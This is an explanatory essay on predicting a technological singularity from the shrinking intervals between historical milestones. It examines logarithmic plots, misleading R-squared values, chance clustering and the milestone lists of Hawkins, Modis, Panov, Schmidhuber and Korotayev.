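# Predicting a Singularity from Shrinking Intervals Between Events

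## Event intervals, logarithmic scales and the idea of a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical change becomes so fast or strange that human affairs cannot go on as before. This use of the word goes back to the 1950s. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Forecasters have since tried to date the singularity from trends in population, economic output and computing power. A simpler method uses only the dates of past events.

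To predict a singularity this way, a forecaster lists major events in order of time (an event sequence) and measures the time from each event to the next (an interval). The intervals get shorter, so the forecaster fits a trend to the shrinkage and extends it to the date when the intervals reach zero. On that trend, events would then be arriving infinitely fast, so the forecaster predicts some kind of break in history at that date or shortly before it.

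The astronomer Gerald Hawkins gave a short version of the argument in his 1983 book *Mindsteps to the Cosmos*. He counted five "mindsteps", or turning points in how people understand the universe. *May Day Magic*, an editorial about the book by Matthews, gives their dates, and the intervals are the differences between those dates. The last column shows the interval ratio, which is each interval divided by the one before it. A ratio below 1 means acceleration.

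| From | To | Interval (years) | Interval ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35,000 BC | 3000 BC | 32,000 | |
| 3000 BC | AD 150 | about 3,150 | 0.10 |
| AD 150 | 1543 | 1,393 | 0.44 |
| 1543 | 1926 | 383 | 0.27 |

Very roughly, each interval is a quarter of the one before. Hawkins's own equation put the next mindstep in 2021, the following two in 2045 and 2051, and the end of the series in 2053.

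### Why the scale is logarithmic

Some lists of this kind start with the origin of the universe and end with the computer, so their intervals range from billions of years to a few years. A chart with a linear scale can't show both legibly. If a billion years takes up a metre of paper, a decade takes up a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre.

A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 years to 100 is as long as the step from 100 million to a billion. Intervals that shrink by the same factor each time therefore fall on a straight line, called a log-linear trend, when plotted on a logarithmic scale against event number. A straight line fitted to Hawkins's four raw intervals gives an impossible value of about minus 5,000 years for the fourth, but one fitted to their logarithms passes reasonably close to all four.

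A logarithmic scale has no zero. Each further step down divides the interval by ten, so the line can fall forever without reaching the bottom. When a forecaster "extends the line to zero", the date comes from adding up all the ever-shorter intervals still to come, whose total can be finite even if there are infinitely many of them. The scale also makes large errors look small. On a chart that covers nine powers of ten, a point that misses the line by a factor of two sits about 3% of the chart's height away from it, but for an interval of 400 years that is an error of centuries.

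### Drawing the line, and judging it

Least squares is the usual way to fit the line. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear regression* (2022), the line is *y = ax + b*, each data point has an error *y − ax − b*, and the method chooses the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. When *y* is the logarithm of an interval, each error depends on the ratio of the actual interval to the predicted one, so an interval twice as long as predicted counts the same whether it lasted two years or two billion. The least-squares line for Hawkins's intervals has each interval 24% as long as the one before.

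People who publish such lines often report R-squared, the share of the variation in the plotted data that the fitted line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line and 0 if the best line is flat. The line fitted to Hawkins's intervals has an R-squared of 0.96. Even a value this high isn't strong support for the trend, for reasons that apply to any list of this sort.

One reason is that a high R-squared does not mean the line has the right shape. University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* fits a straight line to simulated data that follow an obvious curve and gets 0.85. Another is that R-squared depends heavily on how wide a range the data cover. In the same article, a correct model scores 0.94 when the horizontal axis runs from 1 to 10, and 0.15 when it runs from 1 to 2, although the typical prediction error is identical. The formula in Shalizi (2015), in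 *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, makes the reason plain:

R² = *a*² Var(*x*) / (*a*² Var(*x*) + σ²)

Here Var(*x*) is the spread of the data along the horizontal axis and σ² is the scatter around the line. Suppose the horizontal axis is also logarithmic, showing time before the present (a log-log plot). Suppose also that the line has a slope of 1 and the intervals typically differ from the line by a factor of three. If the events are spread evenly over nine powers of ten, R-squared is about 0.96. Over a single power of ten, with the same line and scatter, it is 0.25. So a high R-squared for a list that begins with the Big Bang mostly reflects the wide range of times the list covers.

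Tests of statistical significance cannot show that a straight line is the right model either. Shalizi points out that the standard test of a slope assumes a straight line and checks only whether a sloped line fits better than a flat one. In ten thousand simulations from a curved relationship, the test rejected the flat line every time, with p-values no larger than about 10⁻³⁵, even though the straight line was plainly wrong. R-squared also does not show how wide the error bars on a forecast should be, which is what someone predicting a date needs to know.

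### Shrinking gaps without acceleration

The standard baseline for intervals between events, when nothing is changing, is a Poisson process with a constant rate. In a Poisson process, events occur independently of each other at a given rate, which may vary over time. If the rate is constant, the time to the next arrival is independent of the past, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. This means that neither a long quiet spell nor a recent burst makes another event more likely.

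Events that occur at random at a constant average rate are unevenly spaced. The intervals between them follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. If events come every 10 years on average, 63% of the gaps are shorter than 10 years and about 5% are longer than 30. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a forecaster can simulate such a process by drawing each gap at random from this distribution, independently of the others.

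That independence makes the chance of a shrinking run easy to calculate, because every order of the gaps is equally likely. Four gaps can be ordered in 24 ways, and in only one of them is every gap shorter than the last, so the chance is 1 in 24. For *k* gaps it is 1/*k*!. *Expected number of uniform variates which are strictly increasing* (2022) uses this result for rising runs, and it also holds for falling ones. The formulas in Reese's *Runs in Sequences of Random Ordered Variables* (2023) give an average run of two values in a long random sequence without ties. Longer runs are also common when there are enough places for them to start. A list of twenty gaps from a constant-rate process has about a 47% chance of containing at least four in a row that shrink. A forecaster who starts the chart at the beginning of such a run will see acceleration even though the underlying rate is constant.

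Chance variation around a constant rate is a poor explanation of Hawkins's mindsteps. Each interval is shorter than the one before, and the longest is 84 times the shortest. At a constant rate, only about one in 290 lists of four intervals would have both features. Any flaw in the list more likely lies in how Hawkins picked the events.

Wars are a better example of what chance can do. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The waits between them ranged from 0 to 18 years, averaged 1.91 years, and were statistically indistinguishable from a constant-rate Poisson process. Of the largest quarter of these wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, nine began between 1823 and 1913, about one a decade, and ten began between 1914 and 1939, one every 2.7 years. Anyone plotting these intervals in 1939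 would have seen a convincing acceleration toward permanent war. Over the next 64 years, five more began, one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated histories in which the odds of a large war never change. About 11% of them contained a cluster at least as dense as that of 1914–1939, and 62% contained a lull like the one that followed. These results don't rule out a change in the odds, but Clauset says that any change was not dramatic, and estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last another century before it stood out clearly from chance. Rarer events need even longer records. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait for a conflict with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years, so seventy years without one is weak evidence of a change.

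### Four things called a singularity

Even if the acceleration is real and the forecaster has a date, it still isn't clear what is supposed to happen then. Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and many writers use several at once. Four meanings are worth distinguishing for a prediction drawn from intervals.

- An infinite value in an equation. The curve *k*/(*T\** − *t*) grows without limit as the time *t* approaches *T\**, the pole date. A 1960 equation for world population had its pole in 2026. Few people, if any, expect a real quantity to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which uses "singularity" strictly in this sense, treats the pole as a sign that the model will stop matching reality at some earlier time.
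- A sudden jump, where some quantity moves from one level to another with almost nothing in between. This needs no acceleration beforehand. In one model that Sandberg describes, machine intelligence rises at a perfectly steady pace from a very low level, and people notice little until it crosses the narrow human range, when it seems to leap.
- A change of regime, where a system starts to follow different rules, as water does when it freezes. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, for whom singularities are "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that foreshadow a change of this kind.
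- A period too fast or too strange to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a singularity, means this one. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are merely large but an outsider can hardly see past, and adds that infinity has nothing to do with it.

A fitted curve directly shows only that the equation reaches an infinite value at some date. It is only indirect evidence about a change of regime. If the intervals really have followed a curve with a pole, and nothing real can happen infinitely often, then the pattern must break before the pole date. This is a real prediction but not a specific one, because the break could be either a transformation of society or a slowdown.

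The curve has almost no bearing on a jump, because a jump departs from whatever smooth trend came before. A forecaster can use the curve to calculate when turning points would start to arrive once a year, or once a week, but predicting when an unforeseeable period begins also requires a separate assumption about how much change people can cope with. Ordinary exponential growth, which has no pole, will also cross any such threshold eventually.

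### What a justified prediction would need

The acceleration has to be real, meaning that events of the relevant kind are becoming more frequent and the pattern does not come from chance or from how someone compiled the list.

The forecast also depends on choosing the right curve, because accelerating growth need not become infinite at a finite date. Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, never does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even growth faster than any exponential can lack a pole, a finite date at which the quantity becomes infinite. If a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its own logarithm, the quantity grows doubly exponentially but stays finite at every date. A forecaster who assumes a curve with a pole will get a date from almost any data. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a deliberately absurd exercise with a serious point,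 fits such curves to five measures of AI progress, including the intervals between major model releases. When the five were fitted jointly, the best date was always at the edge of the range searched. When they were fitted separately, only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour had a best-fitting date, so the release intervals did not provide one.

The predicted date must also be narrow enough to use, and Hawkins's intervals give different dates depending on how they are extended. If the forecaster takes all the future intervals from the least-squares line, they run out in about 2032. If the forecaster instead starts from the last actual interval, 383 years, and makes each new interval 24% of the one before, as the line does, they run out in about 2050. Both calculations use the same four numbers and the same slope, and the 18-year difference doesn't include any uncertainty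 from the scatter around the line.

Finally, a prediction needs a reason to expect the curve to continue. Kurzweil's 2005 book included a log-log chart of major events that stopped about thirty years before the present. Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), extended the line to 2005 and found that epochal inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening in 1800, because an axis that measures time before the present always ends at the present.

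Kurzweil replied that it is not valid to extend a log-log line this way, and that the chart showed only that change had sped up in the past. He said a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and only after checking that whatever drives the trend will not run into a limit. This is a sensible rule, and it means that a forecast must be justified by the mechanism behind the trend rather than by the line itself. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI systems that help build their successors would produce a pole only if the time each round takes, from one system to the next, shrinks rapidly toward zero. If training, testing or building hardware sets a minimum time for each round, there is no pole, however large the improvement each round brings.

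## What a straight line through the intervals implies

A forecaster who plots intervals on a logarithmic scale must also choose a horizontal axis, usually the event's number in the list, its calendar date, or the logarithm of the time left before some final date. Shrinking intervals can look like a falling straight line on any of these plots. A line on the calendar plot never implies a pole, but a line on either of the others usually does.

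Suppose five events occur in years 0, 16, 24, 28 and 30, so the gaps between them are 16, 8, 4 and 2 years.

### Against event number

If the logarithm of the interval falls in a straight line against event number, each interval is the same multiple *r* of the one before, with *r* below 1. The intervals then form a geometric series. To find where it ends, call the next interval *d* and the total time still to come *S*. Once the next interval is over, what remains is the same series with every term multiplied by *r*, so

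*S* = *d* + *rS*, which gives *S* = *d* / (1 − *r*)

The pole date is therefore

*T\** = date of the last event + next interval / (1 − *r*)

In the example, *r* is one half and the next gap is 1 year, so *T\** is 30 + 1/(1 − ½), or year 32. Infinitely many events come before then, at years 31, 31.5, 31.75 and so on. A forecaster who knew *r* at year 16, when the next gap is 8 years, would have found the same date, because 16 + 8/(1 − ½) is also 32. If *r* is 1 or more, the remaining intervals have no finite total and there is no pole. If *r* is only slightly below 1, a small error in it moves the date a long way.

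*Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) applies this law to leaps in the evolution of species. It gives the date of event *n* as *Tₙ* = *T\** + (*T₀* − *T\**)*g*⁻ⁿ, where *g* is 1/*r*. For the example, this is 32 − 32/2ⁿ. When *g* is below 1, the formula describes events that grow further apart after a critical date in the past. The study reports this deceleration for echinoderms, the group that includes sea urchins, and for the early evolution of rodents.

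The formula can produce a date from very little data. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who lists Western book printing (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the next is 12 years and the series converges in 1516 + 12/(1 − ½), or 1540. Schmidhuber's own list of computing breakthroughs also has intervals that roughly halve, down to the half-century that ended with the World Wide Web in 1990. The same arithmetic gives 1990 + 25/(1 − ½), or 2040, about when he expects the series to converge.

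Some mechanisms would keep *r* constant. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) models innovation as combining things that already exist, with larger combinations less likely to succeed. Each new element multiplies the number of workable combinations by a constant, 1 + α. Each event therefore multiplies the event rate, ρ, by the same factor, so *r* is 1/(1 + α). The continuous version of the model is dρ/d*t* = βρ², where β = ln(1 + α), and its solution is a hyperbola with a pole.

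Bellina and colleagues warn that this pole depends on treating time as continuous. When their model advances in steps of fixed length, the number of elements stays finite at every date. The fixed step removes the pole. Having separate events would not be enough, because infinitely many of them can occur before a finite date, as they do in the example. If no event could follow another by less than a day, the gaps would stop shrinking a day or two before year 32, and events would continue past that date at one a day.

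### Against calendar time

A straight line against calendar time means that the interval halves every so many years, rather than at every event. Written as a formula, the interval at time *t* is *d₀*e^(−*kt*), where *d₀* is its length at year 0 and *k* is the steepness of the line. Events that come *D* years apart arrive at a rate of 1/*D* per year. If *N* is the number of events so far, then

d*N*/d*t* = 1/interval = e^(*kt*) / *d₀*

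The event rate grows exponentially. The number of events since year 0 is (e^(*kt*) − 1)/(*kd₀*), which becomes enormous but is finite for every *t*.

The conclusion holds even without smoothing the events into a curve. If the events did pile up at some date *T*, the intervals just before *T* would have to shrink to zero. But the line gives an interval of *d₀*e^(−*kT*) at that date, which may be tiny but is never zero.

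Whether a falling line leads to a pole depends on how fast the intervals shrink from one event to the next. When the rate grows exponentially, the interval after the *n*th event is eventually close to a constant divided by *n*, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no limit. When each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, the sum is finite, as with 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never passes 2. So a forecaster can in principle tell the cases apart by checking whether the ratio of each interval to the one before stays constant or rises toward 1.

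In practice, a short list may not show which line is right. The four gaps in the example are exactly geometric, yet a straight line fitted to their logarithms against calendar time, with each gap placed at the date it began, has an R-squared of 0.92. The fitted interval is 18.4 years at year 0 and halves every ten years. It is still two years at year 32, where the event-number line has its pole, and it reaches one year at year 42, a week at about year 99 and a day at about year 127.

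The fitted gaps are too long at both ends (18.4 years instead of 16, and 2.6 instead of 2) and too short in the middle, which suggests that the data follow a curve rather than a straight line. With four real dates, ordinary scatter could easily hide a pattern that small. The halving time also depends on where the forecaster plots each gap. If each is plotted at the date it ended, R-squared is still 0.92, but the halving time drops from ten years to five.

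Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. One of them is Kurzweil (2005), who claims in *The Singularity Is Near* that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of technical approach, doubles every decade. He therefore expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That amount is finite, and he states that growth rates will remain finite too.

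US patents show how one mechanism can produce either kind of growth. Patent offices label each invention with codes for the technologies it draws on. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of distinct codes, as their combinatorial model predicts. But the codes accumulated at a steady pace until about 1980, so patents grew exponentially in calendar time and the model has no pole. A pole requires new things to join the stock from which later things are made, and in this model patents don't become codes.

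### Against the time left before a pole

The remaining plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, with the interval on one and the time left before *T\** on the other. A straight line with a slope of 1 means that each interval is a fixed fraction *c* of the time left when it begins:

interval = *c*(*T\** − *t*)

After that interval, the time left is 1 − *c* times what it was. The next interval is a fraction *c* of the time left, so it is 1 − *c* times the previous interval. This is the geometric series again, with *r* = 1 − *c*. In the example, each interval is half of the time left before year 32: 16 years out of 32, then 8 out of 16, 4 out of 8 and 2 out of 4.

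| Straight line when log interval is plotted against | What shrinks the interval | Event rate | The example after year 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event number | Each event multiplies it by *r* | Hyperbolic | Pole at year 32 |
| Calendar time | Each year cuts it by the same percentage | Exponential | Two-year gaps at year 32, one-year gaps at year 42, no pole |
| Log of time before *T\** (slope 1) | It stays a fixed fraction of the time left | Hyperbolic | Pole at year 32 |

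Other slopes have other consequences. If the slope is *m*, the interval is *c*(*T\** − *t*)^*m*.

- With *m* above 1 there is still a pole, and infinitely many events come before it, but the interval ratio drifts toward 1 instead of staying constant.
- With *m* between 0 and 1 the formula for the rate still becomes infinite at *T\**, yet only a finite number of events come first. At some point the next interval is longer than the time left, and the sequence steps over *T\** without piling up.
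- With *m* equal to 0 the events are evenly spaced, and with *m* below 0 they become rarer as *T\** approaches.

For positive slopes, the event rate ρ rises at a speed proportional to ρ^(1 + 1/*m*). A slope of 1 gives ρ², so doubling the rate quadruples the speed at which it rises. A slope of 2 gives ρ^1.5. Bellina and colleagues get the same exponent for world economic output by assuming that output rises at a speed proportional to output times population, and that population is proportional to the square root of output. Their solution rises as 1/(*T\** − *t*)². As *m* becomes very large, the exponent approaches 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth with no pole. The pole exists only because the exponent exceeds 1, and that excess can be small and hard to measure.

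A forecaster has to know *T\** before drawing this plot's horizontal axis. Many charts instead measure time before the present, which amounts to setting *T\** equal to today. A line with a positive slope on such a chart can only reach an interval of zero at the present. The chart can't show a pole thirty years ahead even if there is one, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present can't include future dates.

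The mistake rarely shows in the data. Suppose someone at year 28 plots the first three gaps of the example against time before year 28, and someone at year 30 plots all four against time before year 30. Both get an R-squared of 0.99 and would conclude that the intervals vanish at about the time of plotting, though the true pole is at year 32. The problem is worse on a chart covering billions of years, because moving the zero by thirty years changes the measured age of a million-year-old event by 0.003% and that of a fifty-year-old event by 60%. The estimated date of the pole therefore depends almost entirely on the last few points.

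The axes also restrict where the points can go. An interval that began 100 years ago and has already ended can't have lasted more than 100 years. So every point lies on or below the diagonal, whatever the events are, and the longest possible interval shrinks to zero as the chart approaches the present. This limit doesn't force the line to fall (events ten years apart lie on a flat line), but it does prevent a slowdown from appearing as long intervals near the present.

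### The Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil exchange

The best-known argument about extending such a line, in 2005 and 2006, was about the log-log chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. For each event, Kurzweil plotted the time until the next one against how long ago the event happened. The earliest point was the origin of life, two billion years before the first complex cells, and the latest was the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

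In Washington Monthly, Drum mostly agreed with the book and accepted that computers would match the human brain in about twenty years. He objected only to this chart, which he said "cheats" by stopping early. When he extended the line to the month before he wrote, it put major inventions about a week apart. On that line, the singularity should have been imminent, not forty years away as Kurzweil forecast.

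The interval of a week comes from setting zero at the present. On a line with a slope of about 1, the interval is a fixed fraction of the time before the present. If that fraction is a quarter, a chart that stops a month ago ends with an interval of about a week, and one that stops an hour ago ends with an interval of fifteen minutes. Drum's result refutes a pole in 2005, because epochal inventions weren't arriving weekly, but it doesn't refute a later pole. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) fitted a pole in 2029 to one of the book's lists. With zero at that date, the interval in 2005 is about twelve years.

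The charge of cheating is also a little unfair. The chart plots each interval at the event that begins it, and the last complete interval began with the personal computer. The same data support a stronger objection. The last event on the list was the Web, so by 2005 the interval after it had already lasted about fifteen years. That was slightly longer than the previous interval, but a constant ratio below 1 requires each interval to be shorter than the one before it.

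In The Technium, Kelly applied the point about Franklin finding a singularity in 1800 to every log-log graph. Kelly didn't think switching to a linear chart would help either, because an exponential curve looks nearly vertical wherever the chart ends. An addendum reproduces drawings by Philip Winston that show this. In the first, the curve turns vertical thirty years out. When Winston extends the curve by another ten years, that point lies on a gentle slope and the curve turns vertical at the new edge instead. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

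Kelly is right about charts that have the present as their zero, as the forecasters at years 28 and 30 illustrate, and right that no point on an exponential curve is special. But the argument fails for a hyperbola whose pole the forecaster estimates from the data. The example's formula gives year 32 whether the forecaster applies it in year 16, 24 or 28. Kelly missed this case by treating a straight log-log line as a picture of exponential growth. As Korotayev explains, an exponential is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic and curved when both are, while a hyperbola does the reverse. Kelly's objection does suggest a useful check. A forecaster should refit the curve using only the data available at each of several past dates, and see whether the pole stays in place or keeps moving later. The forecast of Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 would have failed this check by 1540.

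In replies to Drum by email and to Kelly in May 2006, Kurzweil ruled out extending the log-log line, but allowed a forecaster to put time on a linear axis and the number of years on a logarithmic one. He told Kelly that it "may be valid" to continue the line on such a plot. He also agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but said its effects could still be explosive. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later, the doublings from 10 million nodes looked the same on a logarithmic plot but affected nearly everyone.

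The rule against extending log-log lines is correct for the disputed chart, whose time axis doesn't include the future, but it is too broad in general. If time is measured from a fitted *T\**, a log-log line can be extended up to *T\**. This line shows the same trend as a straight line on a plot of log interval against event number. Whether the extension is credible depends on the evidence for a constant ratio between successive intervals and on what keeps that ratio constant.

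Kurzweil does allow extending the calendar plot, which has no pole. He wrote in the email to Drum that neither exponential nor double exponential growth reaches a mathematical singularity, though both reach "fantastic levels eventually". But the milestones don't form a straight line on these axes. The book plots them this way on the page after the disputed chart, and nearly all of human history is squeezed against the right-hand edge in an almost vertical drop. Korotayev points out that this is the shape of the curve 1/*x*, which the book prints five pages later to illustrate a mathematical singularity but does not connect to the milestones.

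Kurzweil pointed Drum to different data for a chart that could be extended. The data showed how long technologies from the telephone to the cell phone took to reach mass use. Those times aren't intervals between events, so they can't be converted into an event rate. People could adopt each new device twice as fast as the last even if new devices kept appearing at a steady pace.

Kurzweil's comparison of the singularity to an event horizon avoids the objection that nothing real becomes infinite, but the date then depends on a threshold for how much change people can cope with, not on the line alone. The choice of threshold hardly matters if the line implies a pole, a date at which the rate of events becomes infinite. In the example, the event-number line goes from one event a year to one a day within the two years before year 32, while the calendar line fitted to the same four gaps takes 85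 years to do so.

People still use the metaphor, though not always in Kurzweil's sense. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Here the event horizon is a point of no return, reached when AI can improve itself without help. Crossing it would be a change of regime, which a smooth trend in the intervals can neither date nor rule out. When Kelly's essay reappeared in early 2026, a reader similarly objected that in a phase transition the rules can shift abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. The reply, apparently from Kelly, conceded that the essay had conflated the two ideas and that such a transition could come any day.

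## Milestone lists and the dates fitted to them

Most forecasts from milestones use the same few lists, and people have fitted several curves to each. The most widely used list comes from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) by Theodore Modis, a forecasting consultant in Geneva. Modis concluded from the list that change was about to slow down, while Kurzweil used it to argue that change would keep accelerating.

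### Modis's 28 milestones

Modis started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics said the choice could be biased, so Modis turned to other people's timelines and ended up with 302 dates from 13 lists. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, supplied 47 of the dates, the American Museum of Natural History supplied 20, and the Encyclopaedia Britannica supplied 16. The biochemist Paul Boyer contributed a list without dates, and Modis added the dates. Modis also compiled the thirteenth list, with the other twelve at hand, partly because only Sagan's list among those twelve covered the twentieth century.

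Modis then sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider further back, and took the peak of each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. This left 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which share a single date of 1995. A canonical date is only the rough centre of a cluster. The milestone that includes the dinosaur-killing asteroid impact is dated to 54.6 million years ago, although four of the source lists put the impact or the extinction at 65 or 66 million.

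The aim was to measure complexity, which has no agreed unit. Modis defined it indirectly:

importance of a milestone = complexity it adds × time until the next milestone

Modis then assumed that all the milestones are equally important. If *I* is their shared importance, each milestone adds complexity equal to *I* divided by the interval that follows it.

Added complexity is defined here as the reciprocal of the interval before the next milestone, so milestones that come closer together automatically add more complexity. Nobody measured how complex a cell or a computer is. The milestone that includes the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal life, comes 220 million years before the next one. The milestone that combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy comes 45 years before the next, so under this definition it added about five million times as much complexity as the Cambrian one.

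The same dates fit equally well with the opposite assumption, that every milestone adds the same amount of complexity. Importance then shrinks along with the interval, and the transistor's milestone is five million times less important than the Cambrian one. Modis argues that a list of only the top milestones will have a high average importance with little spread around it. Checking this would require a measure of importance other than the time between milestones, and the only one available is that someone chose to list them. Modis warns that the error bars leave out any error from assuming equal importance.

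Modis fitted two curves to the logarithm of added complexity, plotted against milestone number. On the first, an exponential, each interval is 47% as long as the one before. This is the event-number line, so it has a pole. Modis worked out that all future milestones would have to arrive within 26 years of 2000, and rejected this as contrary to common sense. (Modis counted the first new interval from 2000. Counted from the last milestone in 1995, as the definition requires, the series ends in about 2020.)

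The second was a logistic curve, an S-shape that speeds up, passes a midpoint and levels off. Its midpoint was around 1990, which would mean that complexity grew fastest then and that later milestones will come further and further apart. It fitted better than the exponential. If the logistic curve were correct, scatter at least as large as that in the data would occur about 70% of the time, compared with 30% if the exponential were correct, so the test rules out neither curve.

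The two curves separate only at the end of the list, where the exponential gives a last interval of about 29 years but the actual interval is 45 years. Each milestone of the last hundred years has only one date, and therefore no spread, so Modis arbitrarily gave these milestones the average error of the others. The conclusion that change has peaked therefore depends heavily on one person's choice of the final milestones.

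A reviewer told Modis about a separate list of 13 "critical transitions" by Richard Coren. A logistic curve fitted to this list has its midpoint around 1860, 130 years earlier than Modis's own result. Modis considered this exceptionally good agreement for such a coarse list, but called it fortuitous. He reported that other short lists, analysed one at a time, generally agreed much less well.

### Kurzweil's charts and Panov's revolutions

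Kurzweil's 2005 book plots 27 of Modis's milestones, all but the Big Bang, on a log-log chart. Drum and Kelly attacked a different chart, and Korotayev could not establish where its dates came from. Another chart overlays fifteen lists of key events. The lists by Sagan, Boyer, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the University of Arizona are also among the thirteen that Modis used, so the chart adds little independent evidence. Kurzweil based his date for the singularity, 2045, on projections of computing power, not on any of these charts.

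The physicist Alexander Panov presented a separate list in Moscow in 2003. Its 20 "biospheric revolutions" begin with the origin of life four billion years ago and include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, the rise of cities and the steam engine. The last two are the information revolution of about 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. According to Korotayev, Panov assumed a geometric series and estimated that each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before (an interval ratio of about 0.37). The pole, the date at which the intervals shrink to zero, came out at 2004. Panov later studied how scientific and technological growth slows down.

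### Lists with a built-in ratio

Schmidhuber (2007) chose the ratio and the end point first. His survey of the history of AI, *2006*, puts the end of the series at about 2040 and sets each earlier date by counting back a power of two times an 80-year human lifetime. The earliest date, 512 lifetimes before the end, is when modern humans began to spread from Africa. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, the ancient Greeks at 32 and printing in China at 16. The most recent past entry, half a lifetime before the end, is the period around 2000, with personal computers and the Web.

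Schmidhuber asks readers to allow each date an error of not much more than 10%, but some entries need more. The entry at 8 lifetimes, or about 1400, includes both the Mongol Empire at its largest, around 1279, and the start of the Reformation in 1517. Each is nearly 20% away from the target of 640 years before 2040. Even allowing 10% on either side of each target covers about 29% of the logarithmic time scale, so it is not hard to find a well-known event near each one.

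This prediction doesn't use a fitted curve, so 2040 has no error estimate. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber had already reached the same date from the list of computing breakthroughs, and he called that extrapolation a naive guess driven by wishful thinking. The later survey also qualifies the prediction, suggesting that the pattern may come from how people remember the past.

The astrophysicist Laurent Nottale, the palaeontologist Jean Chaline and the economist Pierre Grou estimated the ratio from the median dates of the main economic crises of Western civilisation since the Neolithic, a span of about 8,000 years. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* calls the pattern log-periodic, because events whose intervals shrink by a constant factor are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time left before the pole. In the best fit, each interval is 1.32 ± 0.018 times shorter than the last,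 and the pole falls in 2080 ± 30 years. The three researchers tried a range of pole dates and kept the one with the strongest statistical result, which they say would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

That probability takes the list of crises as given. In the conference volume *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (Vidal, 2009), Chaline describes the related studies of evolution as purely chronological, meaning they ignore what kind of event each date represents. The ratio also depends on how many events the compiler includes. According to *Scale relativity and fractal space-time*, doubling the number of events reduces the ratio from 1.32 to its square root, about 1.15. The pole date should stay the same.

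The three also applied the law to animal lineages, and the results show that a pole may not mark a dramatic event. For the dinosaurs, the pole is about 150 million years ago, when nothing dramatic happened to them, and some 85 million years before they died out. For rodents, it may be as much as 60 million years in the future. Nottale interprets these dates as the point at which a lineage runs out of capacity to evolve in the features studied.

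### Korotayev's refit

Korotayev, a Moscow researcher who works on mathematical models of history, refitted the lists of Modis and Panov with the same method. Korotayev first turned each interval into a rate, by dividing one by the number of years until the next milestone, and plotted it at the date when the interval began. A 45-year wait that starts in 1950 becomes a rate of 1/45 a year in 1950. For Modis's 27 milestones, the best curve was

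rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

where *t* is the calendar year. In 1829, 200 years before the pole, this gives roughly one milestone a century. Two thousand years before the pole it gives one a millennium, and two billion years before, one every billion years. The fit allowed the time left to have an exponent other than 1, but the best exponent was 1.003. R-squared was 0.9989.

Panov's list gave 1.886 / (2027 − *t*), with an exponent of 1.01 and an R-squared of 0.9991. An exponential curve in calendar time fitted Modis's milestones far worse.

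Anyone can reproduce the R-squared of 0.9989 from Modis's dates, but the typical interval differs from the curve by about 20%. For example, the curve gives 1.07 million years between the first stone tools and the next milestone, while the listed interval is 1.65 million years. Differences of this size barely affect R-squared because the intervals range from 45 years to six billion years.

The high R-squared also makes the pole date look much more certain than it is. With the exponent held at 1, poles in 2000 and 2060 both give an R-squared that rounds to 0.999.

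The way Korotayev computed the rates also makes the curve too high. Each rate is an average over the interval that follows, during which milestones are speeding up, but Korotayev plots it at the start of the interval, when the rate was lower. Added up from the formation of the Milky Way to 1950, the curve implies about 38 further milestones, while the list has 25. Plotting each rate at the middle of its interval would lower the constant in the numerator by about 0.5. Korotayev mentions in a footnote that Alexey Fomin did this for Panov's list and got a constant closer to 1 than to 2. The mistake affects any claim about how often milestones occur, but it hardly changes the forecast date (the pole), because in a geometric series the starts, middles and ends of the intervals all converge on the same date.

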